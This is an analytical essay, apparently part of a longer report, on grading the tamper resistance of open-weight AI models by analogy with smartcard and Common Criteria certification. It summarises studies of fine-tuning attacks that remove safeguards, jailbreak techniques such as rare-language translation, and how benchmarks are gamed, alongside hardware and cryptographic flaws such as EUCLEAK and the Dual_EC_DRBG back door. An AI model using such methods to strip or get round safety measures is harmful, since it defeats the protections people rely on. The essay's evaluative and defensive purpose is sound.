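Data filtering should avoid TAR's main problem, since a model can't hide knowledge it never had. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

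They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, and the models still did poorly on the biology test. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, as one would expect if filtering had kept the knowledge out. Fine-tuning on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful subjects.

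The researchers found that a model could score 46% on the standard questions by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. If the invented security target had used the unfiltered questions, an attacker could almost have reached its 48% threshold without teaching the model any biology.

Their attacks were less varied. The main result comes from four fine-tuning runs at a single learning rate. The researchers say they tuned the attacks as well as they could, but they warn that different attacks would probably work better. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips and cost roughly $100 at the price assumed earlier, more than the $26 calculated from the number of operations. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates $200.

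Two later studies give much less reassuring figures.

| Study | Model and subject | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion weights, hazardous biology | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | The filtered model still scored low |
| Rosati and colleagues | The same models and subject | 293 steps | The filtered model nearly caught up with the unfiltered one |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights, medicine | 0.1 million tokens | The filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one |

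In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the filtered model in a mathematically equivalent form that gives the same answers but responds differently to training. After 293 training steps, the rewritten model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. The filtered model reached 58.5% without the rewriting. Rewriting the unfiltered model in a form that learned more slowly also made it look more resistant than the filtered one.

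Their data don't quite support their conclusion that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. On questions that the attacker had not used for training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, though with only three runs of each, the difference could be due to chance. They also stopped the attack after 293 steps. But they did show that an attacker can remove much of filtering's apparent advantage with very little effort, and that the original tests would not have revealed this. They also prove that showing knowledge is absent doesn't show that it is hard to put back, using a small artificial model that contains no information about the forbidden task and still learns it in one step.

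Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. A filtered model with 1 billion weights needed to train on about 100,000 tokens of medical text before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A stronger defence, which periodically trains the model to do worse on medical text during pretraining, raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold at 113 million weights to 20-fold at 1 billion, which is encouraging for larger models. The attack was still tiny in absolute terms, since training the 1-billion-weight model on 2.09 million tokens would cost about three cents at the prices assumed earlier.

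Casper and colleagues describe the wider evidence on filtering as mixed. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well when they try to remove narrow topics or habits such as toxic language.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Differences in step size explain some of the gap between the designers' thousands of steps and the outsiders' several hundred. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 16 examples per step for 10,000 steps, while most of the attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR used 64 examples per step for 1,000 steps. The longer attack therefore had ten times as many steps but only two and a half times as many examples.

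The figures also apply to different safeguards. The outsiders' figure of several hundred steps is mostly for refusal training and unlearning, which developers apply to a finished model. *Deep Ignorance* gives the same estimate for those methods and claims 10,000 steps only for filtering. The two figures are therefore compatible, although the newer tests make the larger one less certain.

For a single defence such as TAR, the figures differ mainly because designers and outsiders measure different things. A designer's 5,000 steps is the longest attack the defence survived, while an outsider's several hundred is the length of an attack that worked. Both figures can be correct, because a defence can survive a long attack of one kind and fail against a shorter attack of another. A buyer needs to know about the easiest attack, so the outsiders' figure is the better guide. For safeguards that developers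 add after pretraining, several hundred steps is probably a generous estimate of what they can withstand. For filtering, nobody has run a broad enough search to give a reliable number.

### Success rates that cannot be compared

Papers often summarise an attack by its success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. These rates usually aren't comparable across papers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight prompt-based attacks on three models with the same 50 requests and scored the results in three ways. Translating the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time, the highest rate of the eight attacks, when a program checked only for the absence of refusal phrases. When a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight.

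The researchers looked at 50 of the supposedly successful answers from one model. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English.

The number of attempts also matters. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly reworded the request led another attack by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both to five answers, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. They also sent a model each original request 100 times without any attack. Every request eventually succeeded according to the phrase check, and half did according to the stricter judge.

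These experiments involved small samples and changed only prompts, and nobody had verified that the stricter judge was accurate. But results in studies of tampering also depend on how success is counted. Kuo and colleagues count a request as a success if any of up to 96 versions of their main attack works. By that measure, the attack beat SEAM on 73% of one set of requests. The rate was 4% with one version chosen at random, and 58% with one version chosen in advance using other requests. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one could easily misjudge the defence.

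A success rate is therefore meaningful only if it is reported with the requests, the judge, the number of attempts and how the attacker chose among them. The 0.74 from TamperBench is an average harmfulness score, not a share of requests, so it is not comparable with the percentages from Kuo and colleagues.

### Why a frozen test stops working

A common set of tests would make safeguards easy to compare, at least for a while. Developers would then start to tune their safeguards to it, even without cheating. If a team builds 20 versions of a defence and keeps the one with the best score, it will tend to keep whatever works against the attacks in that set.

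Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences to resist a weak attack that used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But when the researchers used the full-strength attack, every tuned model had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. If the standard had included only the weak attack, Booster would have looked like a solution.

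A fixed training budget has the same effect. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defences in *A Few Steps Further* and found that each was designed to resist a limited attacker, such as one who trains for only a few steps or makes only small changes to the weights. TAR, for instance, trains against simulated attacks of 64 steps. They then tested six of the defences on four models, at three learning rates, and kept training. All 72 runs ended with a model that was more harmful than at release.

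Even a slight increase counts, but the average increase was large, at 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. The one partial exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general abilities, which would count as at least a partial success for the defence.

The defender has to commit to a design before release, while the attacker can study the released model before deciding how long to train. Extending the test from 500 training steps to 5,000 would help only until developers had tuned their defences to 5,000. *TamperTest*, another benchmark, measures a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, so an evaluator can see whether the safeguard is still holding at the end of the test or has begun to fail.

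### Rules for a battery that lasts

Every model should have to withstand the standard attacks before moving on to a harder test, in which a skilled team gets the safeguard's code and design and a fixed number of hours to devise an adaptive attack. A fixed set of tests cannot include this attack because it is designed for the particular safeguard. The team should also double the training budget of its best attack and report whether the safeguard holds up less well. If so, the safeguard has only delayed the attacker, and the certificate should include the length of the delay.

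Some of the test has to stay secret. FIPS laboratories use fresh keys and messages for each product, so a vendor can't pass by storing the right answers. Evaluators of a model could publish the types of attack and the software but withhold the questions, the training data and some of the settings. They should also limit how often a developer may submit a model, because every score reveals something about the hidden material. Keeping test material secret doesn't conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the safeguard itself remains public. After each round, the evaluators can write new questions and publish the old ones so that outsiders can check their work.

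New attacks should join the test set on a schedule, perhaps twice a year, once a second team has reproduced them. The low-resource attacks that Kuo and colleagues tried would have qualified in 2026. Old attacks should stay in the set, because a new defence may reopen a weakness that an earlier one had closed. Each edition needs a number, since passing the third edition may mean much less once the fifth is out. Evaluators can rerun the new attacks on models that people still use, which is easier than retesting most products because the weights never change.

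The report on a model should list, in order, the worst case and the attack that produced it, the score before tampering, the loss of usefulness, the number of runs and the average. For the version of TAR that Qi and colleagues tested, the first line would be a biology score above 60%, compared with 70% with no defence. Readers would learn more about the model's security from that line than from the average of 35.2% alone.

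## Grading resistance by what an attack costs

A test battery shows which attacks defeat a safeguard, but a buyer also needs to know whether those attacks take a student an afternoon or a team of specialists half a year. Common Criteria evaluators score the time and expertise an attack requires. That score determines one of the two grades a product can earn, and the announcement about Windows 2000 quoted the other one.

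### Two grades for one product

The evaluation assurance level (EAL) grades how deeply a laboratory examined the product. Each level is a predefined set of requirements (ISO's edition of the standard, 2022). *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard*, a tutorial from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, gives the levels' names (Lomne, 2016).

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested |
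| EAL2 | Structurally tested |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested |

A semiformal design uses a restricted notation with fixed meanings, and a formal one uses mathematics. Most of the extra work at higher levels goes into showing that the product matches its documents. Lomne lists six classes of requirements. Five are for checking conformity, for example that of the design, the manuals and the developer's tests, and the sixth, vulnerability assessment, is for checking whether somebody can break the product.

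That class has its own grades, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, which describe the attacker the product resists, much as UL's ratings do for safes. FMV, the agency that runs Sweden's certification scheme, explains that an evaluation at AVA_VAN.2 covers attackers with "Basic" attack potential and doesn't consider attacks that need "Moderate" potential or more. A product can therefore pass with weaknesses that a better-equipped attacker could use.

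Each EAL requires a minimum AVA_VAN level, such as AVA_VAN.3 for EAL4. If a vendor asks for more than the EAL requires, the grade gets a plus sign. But the extra requirement may have nothing to do with attackers, so "EAL4+" alone doesn't show which attackers the product resists. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, avoids this ambiguity in a certificate for an Infineon chip by stating both EAL 6 and AVA_VAN.5 (BSI, 2026).

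### Scoring an attack

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a draft of *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* in 2025. The document sets out the scoring rules for the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. It divides an attack into two phases. In identification, someone works out the attack, demonstrates it once and writes step-by-step instructions. In exploitation, a different attacker follows those instructions to repeat it on another card.

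Evaluators give points for both phases and add them up:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour / a day / a week / a month; over a month / four months | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3; 5 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6; 8 / 10 |
| Expertise: layman / proficient / expert / experts in several fields | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the product: public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 |
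| Access: under 10 samples / under 30 / under 100 / over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Equipment: none / standard / specialised / bespoke / several kinds of bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |

A proficient attacker can follow a written procedure and adjust the settings it describes. An expert can devise a new attack or adapt a published one to a different target. Evaluators classify equipment mainly by its purchase price: up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything above that is bespoke. Needing knowledge that only a few individuals have adds nine points to an attack's identification score. Needing special samples, such as cards with some protections switched off, can add up to nine more.

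A day's work scores three points in the exploitation phase but only one in identification, presumably because a criminal has to repeat that work on every card. The general Common Criteria method doesn't separate the two phases. ENISA explains that people who rely on smartcard certificates need to know both what the first demonstration requires and what the attack requires once somebody has put a script online.

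The total determines the band:

| Total points | The product resists attackers with | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | AVA_VAN.1 |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The grade depends on the easiest successful attack. According to Lomne, a security chip reaches AVA_VAN.5 if every attack the laboratory tries either fails or scores at least 31.

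Lomne works through several invented attacks. In one, a chip encrypts with AES and has no protection against an attacker who measures its power consumption or radiation. An expert needs about three hours of measurements to develop the attack, and a proficient person can then repeat it in under an hour. The total is 9 + 6 = 15, so the chip gets no rating. A second chip varies its timing and masks the values it computes with. The expert now needs a million measurements, a confidential datasheet and a special sample, for a total of 17 + 10 = 27. The current rules give one more point for the sample, which would make the total 28. In a third attack, an expert uses bespoke equipment and the chip's hardware source code to get through its shield and read the signals inside. The total is 22 + 16 = 38. Of the three attacks, a chip with AVA_VAN.5 may be vulnerable only to this one.

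### Two ratings for an open-weight model

ENISA wrote these rules for smartcards and similar devices. The two ratings below apply them to a language model only as an illustration, and no certification body has endorsed the ratings. Knowledge and access score zero in both, because the weights are public and the attacker needs only one downloaded copy.

The first is a known fine-tuning attack that a proficient person repeats in under a day on standard equipment:

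1 (time) + 2 (expertise) + 1 (equipment) = 4

The inventor of an attack may have needed far more time and skill than someone repeating it, but under ENISA's rules, the certification body sets a date after which the work of developing the attack no longer adds points.

The second is the hardest case that the table allows. Experts in several fields work for more than four months and need several kinds of bespoke equipment:

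6 + 7 + 7 = 20

Even that total is too high, because the full seven points for equipment require different kinds of bespoke machines for different steps. A huge cluster of identical chips is only one kind, so it would get five points, for a total of 18.

Exploitation adds nothing to either score if the attacker shares the altered model. ENISA applies a similar rule when the first attacker extracts a secret master key common to all the cards. The instructions for the next attacker then include the key, so nobody has to repeat the attack and exploitation earns no points. An altered model is even easier to reuse than a master key because it is ready to use. ENISA concedes that full sharing is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves, but it takes only one person to post an altered model for others to use.

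If every user had to repeat the hardest attack in full, exploitation would add 10 + 6 + 8 = 24 points, for a total of 44. Sharing therefore lowers the model's rating from High to Basic.

A developer could gain points by keeping the safeguard's design secret, since an attack that requires critical knowledge scores six more points for identification. That would go against Kerckhoffs's principle, and the developer would lose the points if the design leaked. Without secrets, no successful attack on an open-weight model can score above 20. The model could still get the top grade if the laboratory found no successful attack, or if the only one took too long to be useful. A laboratory that stops after three months might therefore award High to a model that would get Basic at best if further testing broke it in the fifth month.

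Realistic attacks score much lower than 20. The invented security target from earlier allowed two engineers 80 hours of work in total, or about a week each. If one of them counts as an expert and they use standard equipment, an attack that uses the whole budget scores 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. An expert who needed nearly a month would score 9. Both fall in the "No rating" band along with the one-day attack, so a safeguard that lasts a day gets the same smartcard rating as one that lasts nearly a month.

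### The cost of running the model

One could object that exploitation isn't free, because somebody who downloads a large altered model still has to run it. A server with enough memory can cost more than €200,000, which makes it bespoke equipment and earns six points. The grade depends on how an evaluator treats this cost:

| Reading of exploitation | Known attack | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model is shared, so no points | 4, no rating | 20, Basic |
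| Users need standard equipment to run it | 6, no rating | 22, Enhanced-Basic |
| Users need specialised equipment | 8, no rating | 24, Enhanced-Basic |
| Users need bespoke equipment | 10, no rating | 26, Moderate |
| Every user has to repeat the attack | 11, no rating | 44, High |

The objection could therefore raise the hardest case by two bands, but it doesn't affect the easy attack. Few users would have to buy a server, though. ENISA's definition of equipment includes cloud and online services, and evaluators may reconsider whether a machine is bespoke if people can rent it. Lomne counts an online key-guessing service as no equipment. Somebody could also host the altered model and let others use it through a web browser. Smaller models don't need a server, and many can run on a high-end graphics card, which ENISA lists as standard equipment.

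More importantly, the safeguard doesn't cause this expense. An honest user needs the same server to run the original model, and an attacker would need it even if the model had never had a safeguard. A criminal with a stolen master key may also need equipment to use it, but ENISA still awards no points for exploitation. The first reading in the table is therefore the most faithful. The cost of running a model limits who can misuse it, but it should be counted in an assessment of the model's overall risk rather than in a grade for tamper resistance.

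### Whether higher levels mean better security

A grade is useful to buyers only if products with higher grades are harder to break. Janovsky and colleagues tested this on their collection of 5,356 active and archived certificates. They used software to match certified products by name with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and found 362 products with at least one known vulnerability. They then compared each product's grades with the number and average severity of the vulnerabilities that became public while its certificate was valid.

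The measure, ρ, ranges from −1 to 1. It is negative if products with higher grades tend to have fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

| Grade | Link with number of vulnerabilities | Link with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02, not significant | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN | −0.08 | −0.34 |

A higher EAL was therefore not significantly correlated with the number of known vulnerabilities, but it was correlated with lower severity. Janovsky and colleagues call the correlations with severity strong, which seems overstated. Squaring the EAL correlation of −0.28 gives about 0.08, so the ranking by EAL accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranking by severity. The figure for AVA_VAN is about 12%.

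The grade for the attacker resisted was a slightly better guide than the grade for depth, as one would hope. But the strongest correlations (−0.35) were with two requirements about how carefully the developer tracks versions and components. Perhaps organised developers make fewer serious mistakes, or perhaps the kinds of product that get high grades are simpler. The study can't separate these explanations from an effect of the evaluation itself.

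The number of known vulnerabilities is also a poor measure of security, because researchers look much harder for them in a popular operating system than in an obscure network device. The matching also introduces some error. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct, but the software had probably missed other matches.

The largest gap is smartcards, which Janovsky and colleagues left out because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. They had found only two distinct vulnerabilities in certified smartcards, affecting 23 certificates. According to Slegers's *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security* (2017), smartcards accounted for most certificates at AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade for resisting attackers: 98% of all those issued since 1999 and 92% of those from the previous five years. Janovsky and colleagues' study therefore provides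 very little evidence about this grade, which is the most relevant one for a product that an attacker can take home.

### EUCLEAK

A single case from 2024 fills part of that gap. Secure elements are small chips that store secret keys in products such as bank cards and passports, and they are supposed to protect the keys even when an attacker has the chip. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a flaw in the cryptographic library of Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers of these chips. The flaw let Roche copy the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in to websites.

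The chip proves its identity with digital signatures, and each signature uses a new secret number. Anyone who learns that number can calculate the permanent key. One step of Infineon's calculation took slightly longer for some numbers than for others, and Roche could measure the differences from the chip's electromagnetic radiation. Infineon had tried to hide the secret number by multiplying it by a random number, but the random number was too short.

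Attackers need physical access to the device and have to open its case, but a few minutes of measurements are enough. The calculation then took Roche about a day, and he thinks better software could do it in under an hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey he also used a €30,000 oscilloscope, which he believes was unnecessary. The project took two years, with long breaks.

The flaw had existed for 14 years, during which the chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. ENISA now suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip. At that rate, 80 evaluations would take 20 person-years, although repeat evaluations probably took less time and the laboratories had much else to check. The laboratories also had access to the source code, which Roche did not have.

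An unofficial rating under ENISA's current rules shows how serious the oversight was. For identification, Roche gets five points for more than a month of work, five for expertise and three for specialised equipment. He gets two more for realising that he could practise on a similar card, which he could buy freely and load with keys he knew. To repeat the attack, a proficient person needs less than a day and specialised equipment:

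(5 + 5 + 3 + 2) + (3 + 2 + 4) = 24

The total rises to 28 if identification takes over four months, exploitation takes a week and the second attacker is an expert. Either way, the attack scores below the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires, so a laboratory that had found the attack should have refused the grade.

The practical damage was limited. Roche advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because the devices protect against phishing and an attack requires physical access. Infineon had developed a fix by July 2024, and Yubico had already switched new devices to its own library, but owners of older YubiKeys can't update them. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI said Germany's identity card was not vulnerable and issued three new certificates for chips with corrected software while it continued to examine other products.

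EUCLEAK shows that an AVA_VAN.5 rating means evaluators found no attack below 31 points, which is a weaker claim than that no such attack exists. It doesn't show that evaluations are useless, since nobody knows how many other flaws the laboratories caught before the chips went on sale. As with repeated attempts in a public contest, 80 evaluations provide much less evidence if the evaluators share methods.

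### Points or a pass mark

An AI standard that used points to grade models would show differences in resistance that a pass-or-fail test with a fixed budget would miss. For example, a $420 test would fail both a safeguard that an attacker can remove for $5 and one that costs $400 to remove. The second developer would get no credit for making the attack 80 times as expensive, and buyers couldn't tell which model was better. Grades would also let a regulator require a higher grade for a more dangerous model without designing a new test.

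But the smartcard points are less exact than they look. Replacing a proficient attacker with an expert adds three points in identification, the same as extending the work from under an hour to nearly a month, and nobody has shown that those two changes make an attack equally difficult. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares the smartcard scale with the general Common Criteria method, which gives up to 19 points for time, while the smartcard scale gives up to six for time in identification. Under the general method, the hardest attack on an open-weight model would score 19 + 8 + 9 = 36 if it took more than six months. That total isn't directly comparable with the smartcard total of 20, because the general method has its own bands, but time would account for over half of the 36 points and less than a third of the 20.

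Laboratories and developers also negotiate the totals, and a single point can change the grade. The laboratory proposes a score, the developer can challenge it, and the certification body settles any disagreement.

O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices. He complains that people apply the smartcard method where it doesn't belong because there are few accepted alternatives. For connected devices, he worries most about remote attacks and attacks that spread easily from one device to many. He describes an attack on a phone's secure software that combined four vulnerabilities, each worth six to eight points in identification. ENISA's rules score the whole chain once and normally take the highest level of expertise and equipment, so extra steps add few points except for time. An AI model with several layers of safeguards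 would have the same problem, since an attack that defeated all of them might score only slightly higher than an attack that defeated one.

AI assistance also makes resistance harder to grade. Expertise can contribute seven of the 20 points in the hardest case, and AI models can increasingly supply it, as *CryptanalysisBench* showed for cryptography. Suppose a month-long attack by an expert scores 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. If an AI agent lets a layman do the same work in a day, the score falls to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, although the safeguard hasn't changed. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic for his group, and ENISA expects to revise its equipment tables as tools improve and become cheaper.

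The agent itself might count as equipment. ENISA's bespoke category includes tools with restricted distribution, so a model that only approved researchers can use could add five points to an attack's score. The score would drop by four points once a similar model became a standard download.

A pass mark has the same weakness, because the budget in a security target also assumes a certain level of skill. The sensible response is to specify which AI tools the attackers had and when they used them. Evaluators could also replace the expertise points with the price of the labour and tools, then grade the total cost by factors of ten:

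grade = log₁₀(total cost in dollars), rounded down

At the $200 an hour assumed earlier, a known attack that takes eight hours and $26 of computing costs $1,626, which corresponds to grade 3. An attack that uses the invented target's whole budget costs $16,420, which corresponds to grade 4. If an AI agent cut the human work in the second attack to eight hours but added $500 in fees, the attack would cost $2,520 and the safeguard would drop to grade 3. Two laboratories whose cost estimates differed by a factor of two would still usually give the same grade.

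The cost of pretraining an unprotected replacement sets an upper limit on this scale. For a model with 7 billion weights, that cost is about $87,500 for computing, plus labour, so a grade above 5 would mean little if the attacker can get suitable data.

A certificate should separately list any rare data or special access an attack requires, because a cost in money doesn't show how hard these are to get. It should also give the cost of repeating the attack, which is close to zero once somebody has shared the altered model. Finally, it should record how thorough the evaluation was. "Grade 4 after 2,000 hours of attacks by three independent teams" is much better evidence than "grade 4 after one weekend", even though the cheapest known attack costs the same.

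## Choosing evaluators and guarding against conflicts of interest

A certificate reporting 2,000 hours of attacks is weak evidence of security if the attackers had a reason to find nothing. In most certification schemes the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory's next contract depends on a company that wants its product to pass. Evaluators who take no money from vendors can also have conflicts of interest. The NSA helped write two American encryption standards, one with a weakness that suited the agency and one with a suspected back door.

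### Who pays the laboratory

The first American evaluators worked for the government. In 1970 a task force led by Willis Ware advised the Department of Defense that a computer system should be inspected by experts acting for the authority responsible for it. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria back to that advice. The NSA ran the scheme that followed, known as the Orange Book, and had its own engineers examine the products.

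Those engineers had no reason to please a vendor, but they were slow. Anderson and Fuloria report in *Certification and Evaluation* that a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process, which then often took two or three years, so certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. European governments let commercial laboratories do the less demanding evaluations, and Common Criteria adopted that model after the Cold War.

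A laboratory now needs two kinds of approval. An accreditation body checks its staff, equipment and methods against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. The standard also requires laboratories to manage threats to their impartiality. The government body that issues certificates then licenses the laboratory and can revoke the licence. The vendor picks a laboratory from the approved list and pays the fee.

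Vendors prefer a laboratory that asks few questions and finishes quickly. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep a laboratory strict, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of none that had ever lost one, and they report that strict laboratories complain of losing business. Anderson and Fuloria give an example of why governments hesitate to act against laboratories. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany thought French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers work, were insecure. The French wrote requirements that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate the proposals. Britain had to either accept them or cast doubt on a laboratory it had licensed, and it accepted them.

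A lenient scheme can also attract untrustworthy customers. In 2006 the researcher Ben Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be malicious as random websites. A dishonest operator could buy the seal for less than it would cost to clean up the site. A certificate is informative only if it costs less to get one for a good product than for a bad one.

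It helps if the evaluator works for somebody who bears the losses. UL, the organisation that rates safes, began in 1894 by testing products such as fire doors for insurers, who had to pay when a building burned. But UL's standard for high-security locks later required resistance to picking and did not cover "bumping", a simple technique that opens most of them. Anderson and Fuloria say that the vendors had in effect written the standard.

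### Two certified card readers

In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) tested how well certification had protected people who pay by card. They bought two of the most widely used PIN entry devices in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for less than $20 each. Shoppers insert a bank card into these devices and type its PIN.

Both models had passed Visa's evaluation. Visa required a device to meet at least one of four conditions, for example that inserting a bug to steal PINs would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. Neither device met any of them. The researchers tapped the Ingenico with a bent paperclip, through a rear compartment large enough to hide a recorder, and the Dione with a needle through a small drilled hole. With practice, attaching the tap took minutes. It captured the PIN and enough data to make a counterfeit card for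 cash machines that don't read chips. With the consent of the owner and the BBC journalist whose card they used, the researchers repeated the attack in a London shop without setting off the device's alarm.

The devices had serious protection, including switches that detect opening and, in the Ingenico, a mesh that detects drilling. These defenses mostly guarded the secrets of banks and merchants, while the line that carried the customer's PIN was unencrypted and easy to reach.

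### How the certifiers replied

In November 2007 Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson sent a draft to Visa, both manufacturers, the banks' trade association APACS and the intelligence agency GCHQ, which was responsible for Common Criteria in Britain. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* describes the replies. Ingenico and Visa never answered the researchers' questions. Verifone, which by then owned Dione, wouldn't say who had evaluated its device.

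APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to revoke its approval of the Ingenico. It said that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed, and that criminals had simpler methods and had compromised very few devices in Britain. It refused to name the laboratory or release the report, and said it knew of no credible evaluation process that made reports public. But GCHQ told the researchers that Common Criteria reports must be public.

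Both organisations could say this because the Ingenico was "Common Criteria Evaluated" and not "Common Criteria Certified". A licensed laboratory had tested the device and APACS had approved it, but no government body had reviewed the work. GCHQ didn't object to the word "evaluated". It argued that in a real certification, the government's direct involvement in each evaluation counters any race to the bottom.

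GCHQ was partly right, because the i3300 never went through the review meant to catch lenient laboratories, so its failure reveals little about how well that review works. EUCLEAK is better evidence, because the flaw went undetected through about 80 official certifications, although it was far harder to find than the i3300's paperclip-sized hole. But GCHQ's answer didn't help shoppers, who couldn't be expected to know the difference between "evaluated" and "certified". Murdoch and colleagues also point out that nobody can revoke a laboratory's licence if its name is secret.

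### Whether payment was to blame

Drimer and colleagues blame several causes, including the vendor's choice of laboratory. The banks had saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts by issuing cards that couldn't encrypt the PIN, and they often held customers responsible for the resulting fraud. The payment system's specifications and test documents, including Visa's additions, ran to more than 3,600 pages, but designers had no short explanation of which connections they had to protect. The researchers also doubted that any cheap, compact device could meet the requirements, so the laboratories may have faced an impossible task.

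That last cause is a particular danger for tamper resistance, since no known safeguard withstands attacks with a large budget. If a standard requires more than any developer can achieve, a laboratory that wants to keep its customers will look for a way to interpret the standard so that models pass.

A study of two devices with secret evaluation reports can't show how much the payment mattered. Better evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories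 exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. The experiment shows that the usual arrangement produced false reports, but it doesn't show which change mattered most, because several were made at once.

Drimer and colleagues proposed a different remedy. The certification body would pay anyone who found a vulnerability in a certified product on which the public has to rely: $10,000 if the product was certified at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. A careless laboratory would then cost the certification body money. The effect might be modest. If extra checking lowers the chance of a $100,000 claim from 20% to 10%, it saves the certification body $10,000 on average, enough to pay for 50 hours of work at $200 an hour.

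### The length of the DES key

A publicly funded evaluator can still have a conflict of interest. Around 1970, NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, turned to the NSA for help with a public encryption standard. The NSA had to protect American communications but also to read foreign ones. Bernstein quotes an internal NSA history, partly released in 2008 and 2013. According to that history, officials wanted a standard that would resist almost everyone but was "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature". They also hoped that one influential standard would drive out competing ciphers.

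The NSA gave a security clearance to Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's work on the cipher that became DES, and collaborated with the company on the design. It helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys. It also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. At the speed of the 1999 search, trying every key would take about three and a half days for a 56-bit key, 19 minutes for a 48-bit key and 2.4 years for a 64-bit key.

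In 1978 Tuchman told an interviewer that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire". A year later its director, Bobby Inman, said publicly that allegations of tampering were totally false. Outsiders waited three decades for the NSA's own account. The agency had given IBM some excellent and some harmful advice, and users could not tell which was which.

### A suspected back door

Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST published in a 2006 standard, generates random numbers from two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added together, so a point can be multiplied by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it outputs most of the first coordinate of the point sQ, then replaces s with the first coordinate of sP.

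Working backwards from sQ to s is infeasible. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. The generator withholds only 16 bits of the coordinate, so an eavesdropper can reconstruct sQ by trying 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying it by d gives

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. Anyone who knows d can therefore predict all later output, including encryption keys.

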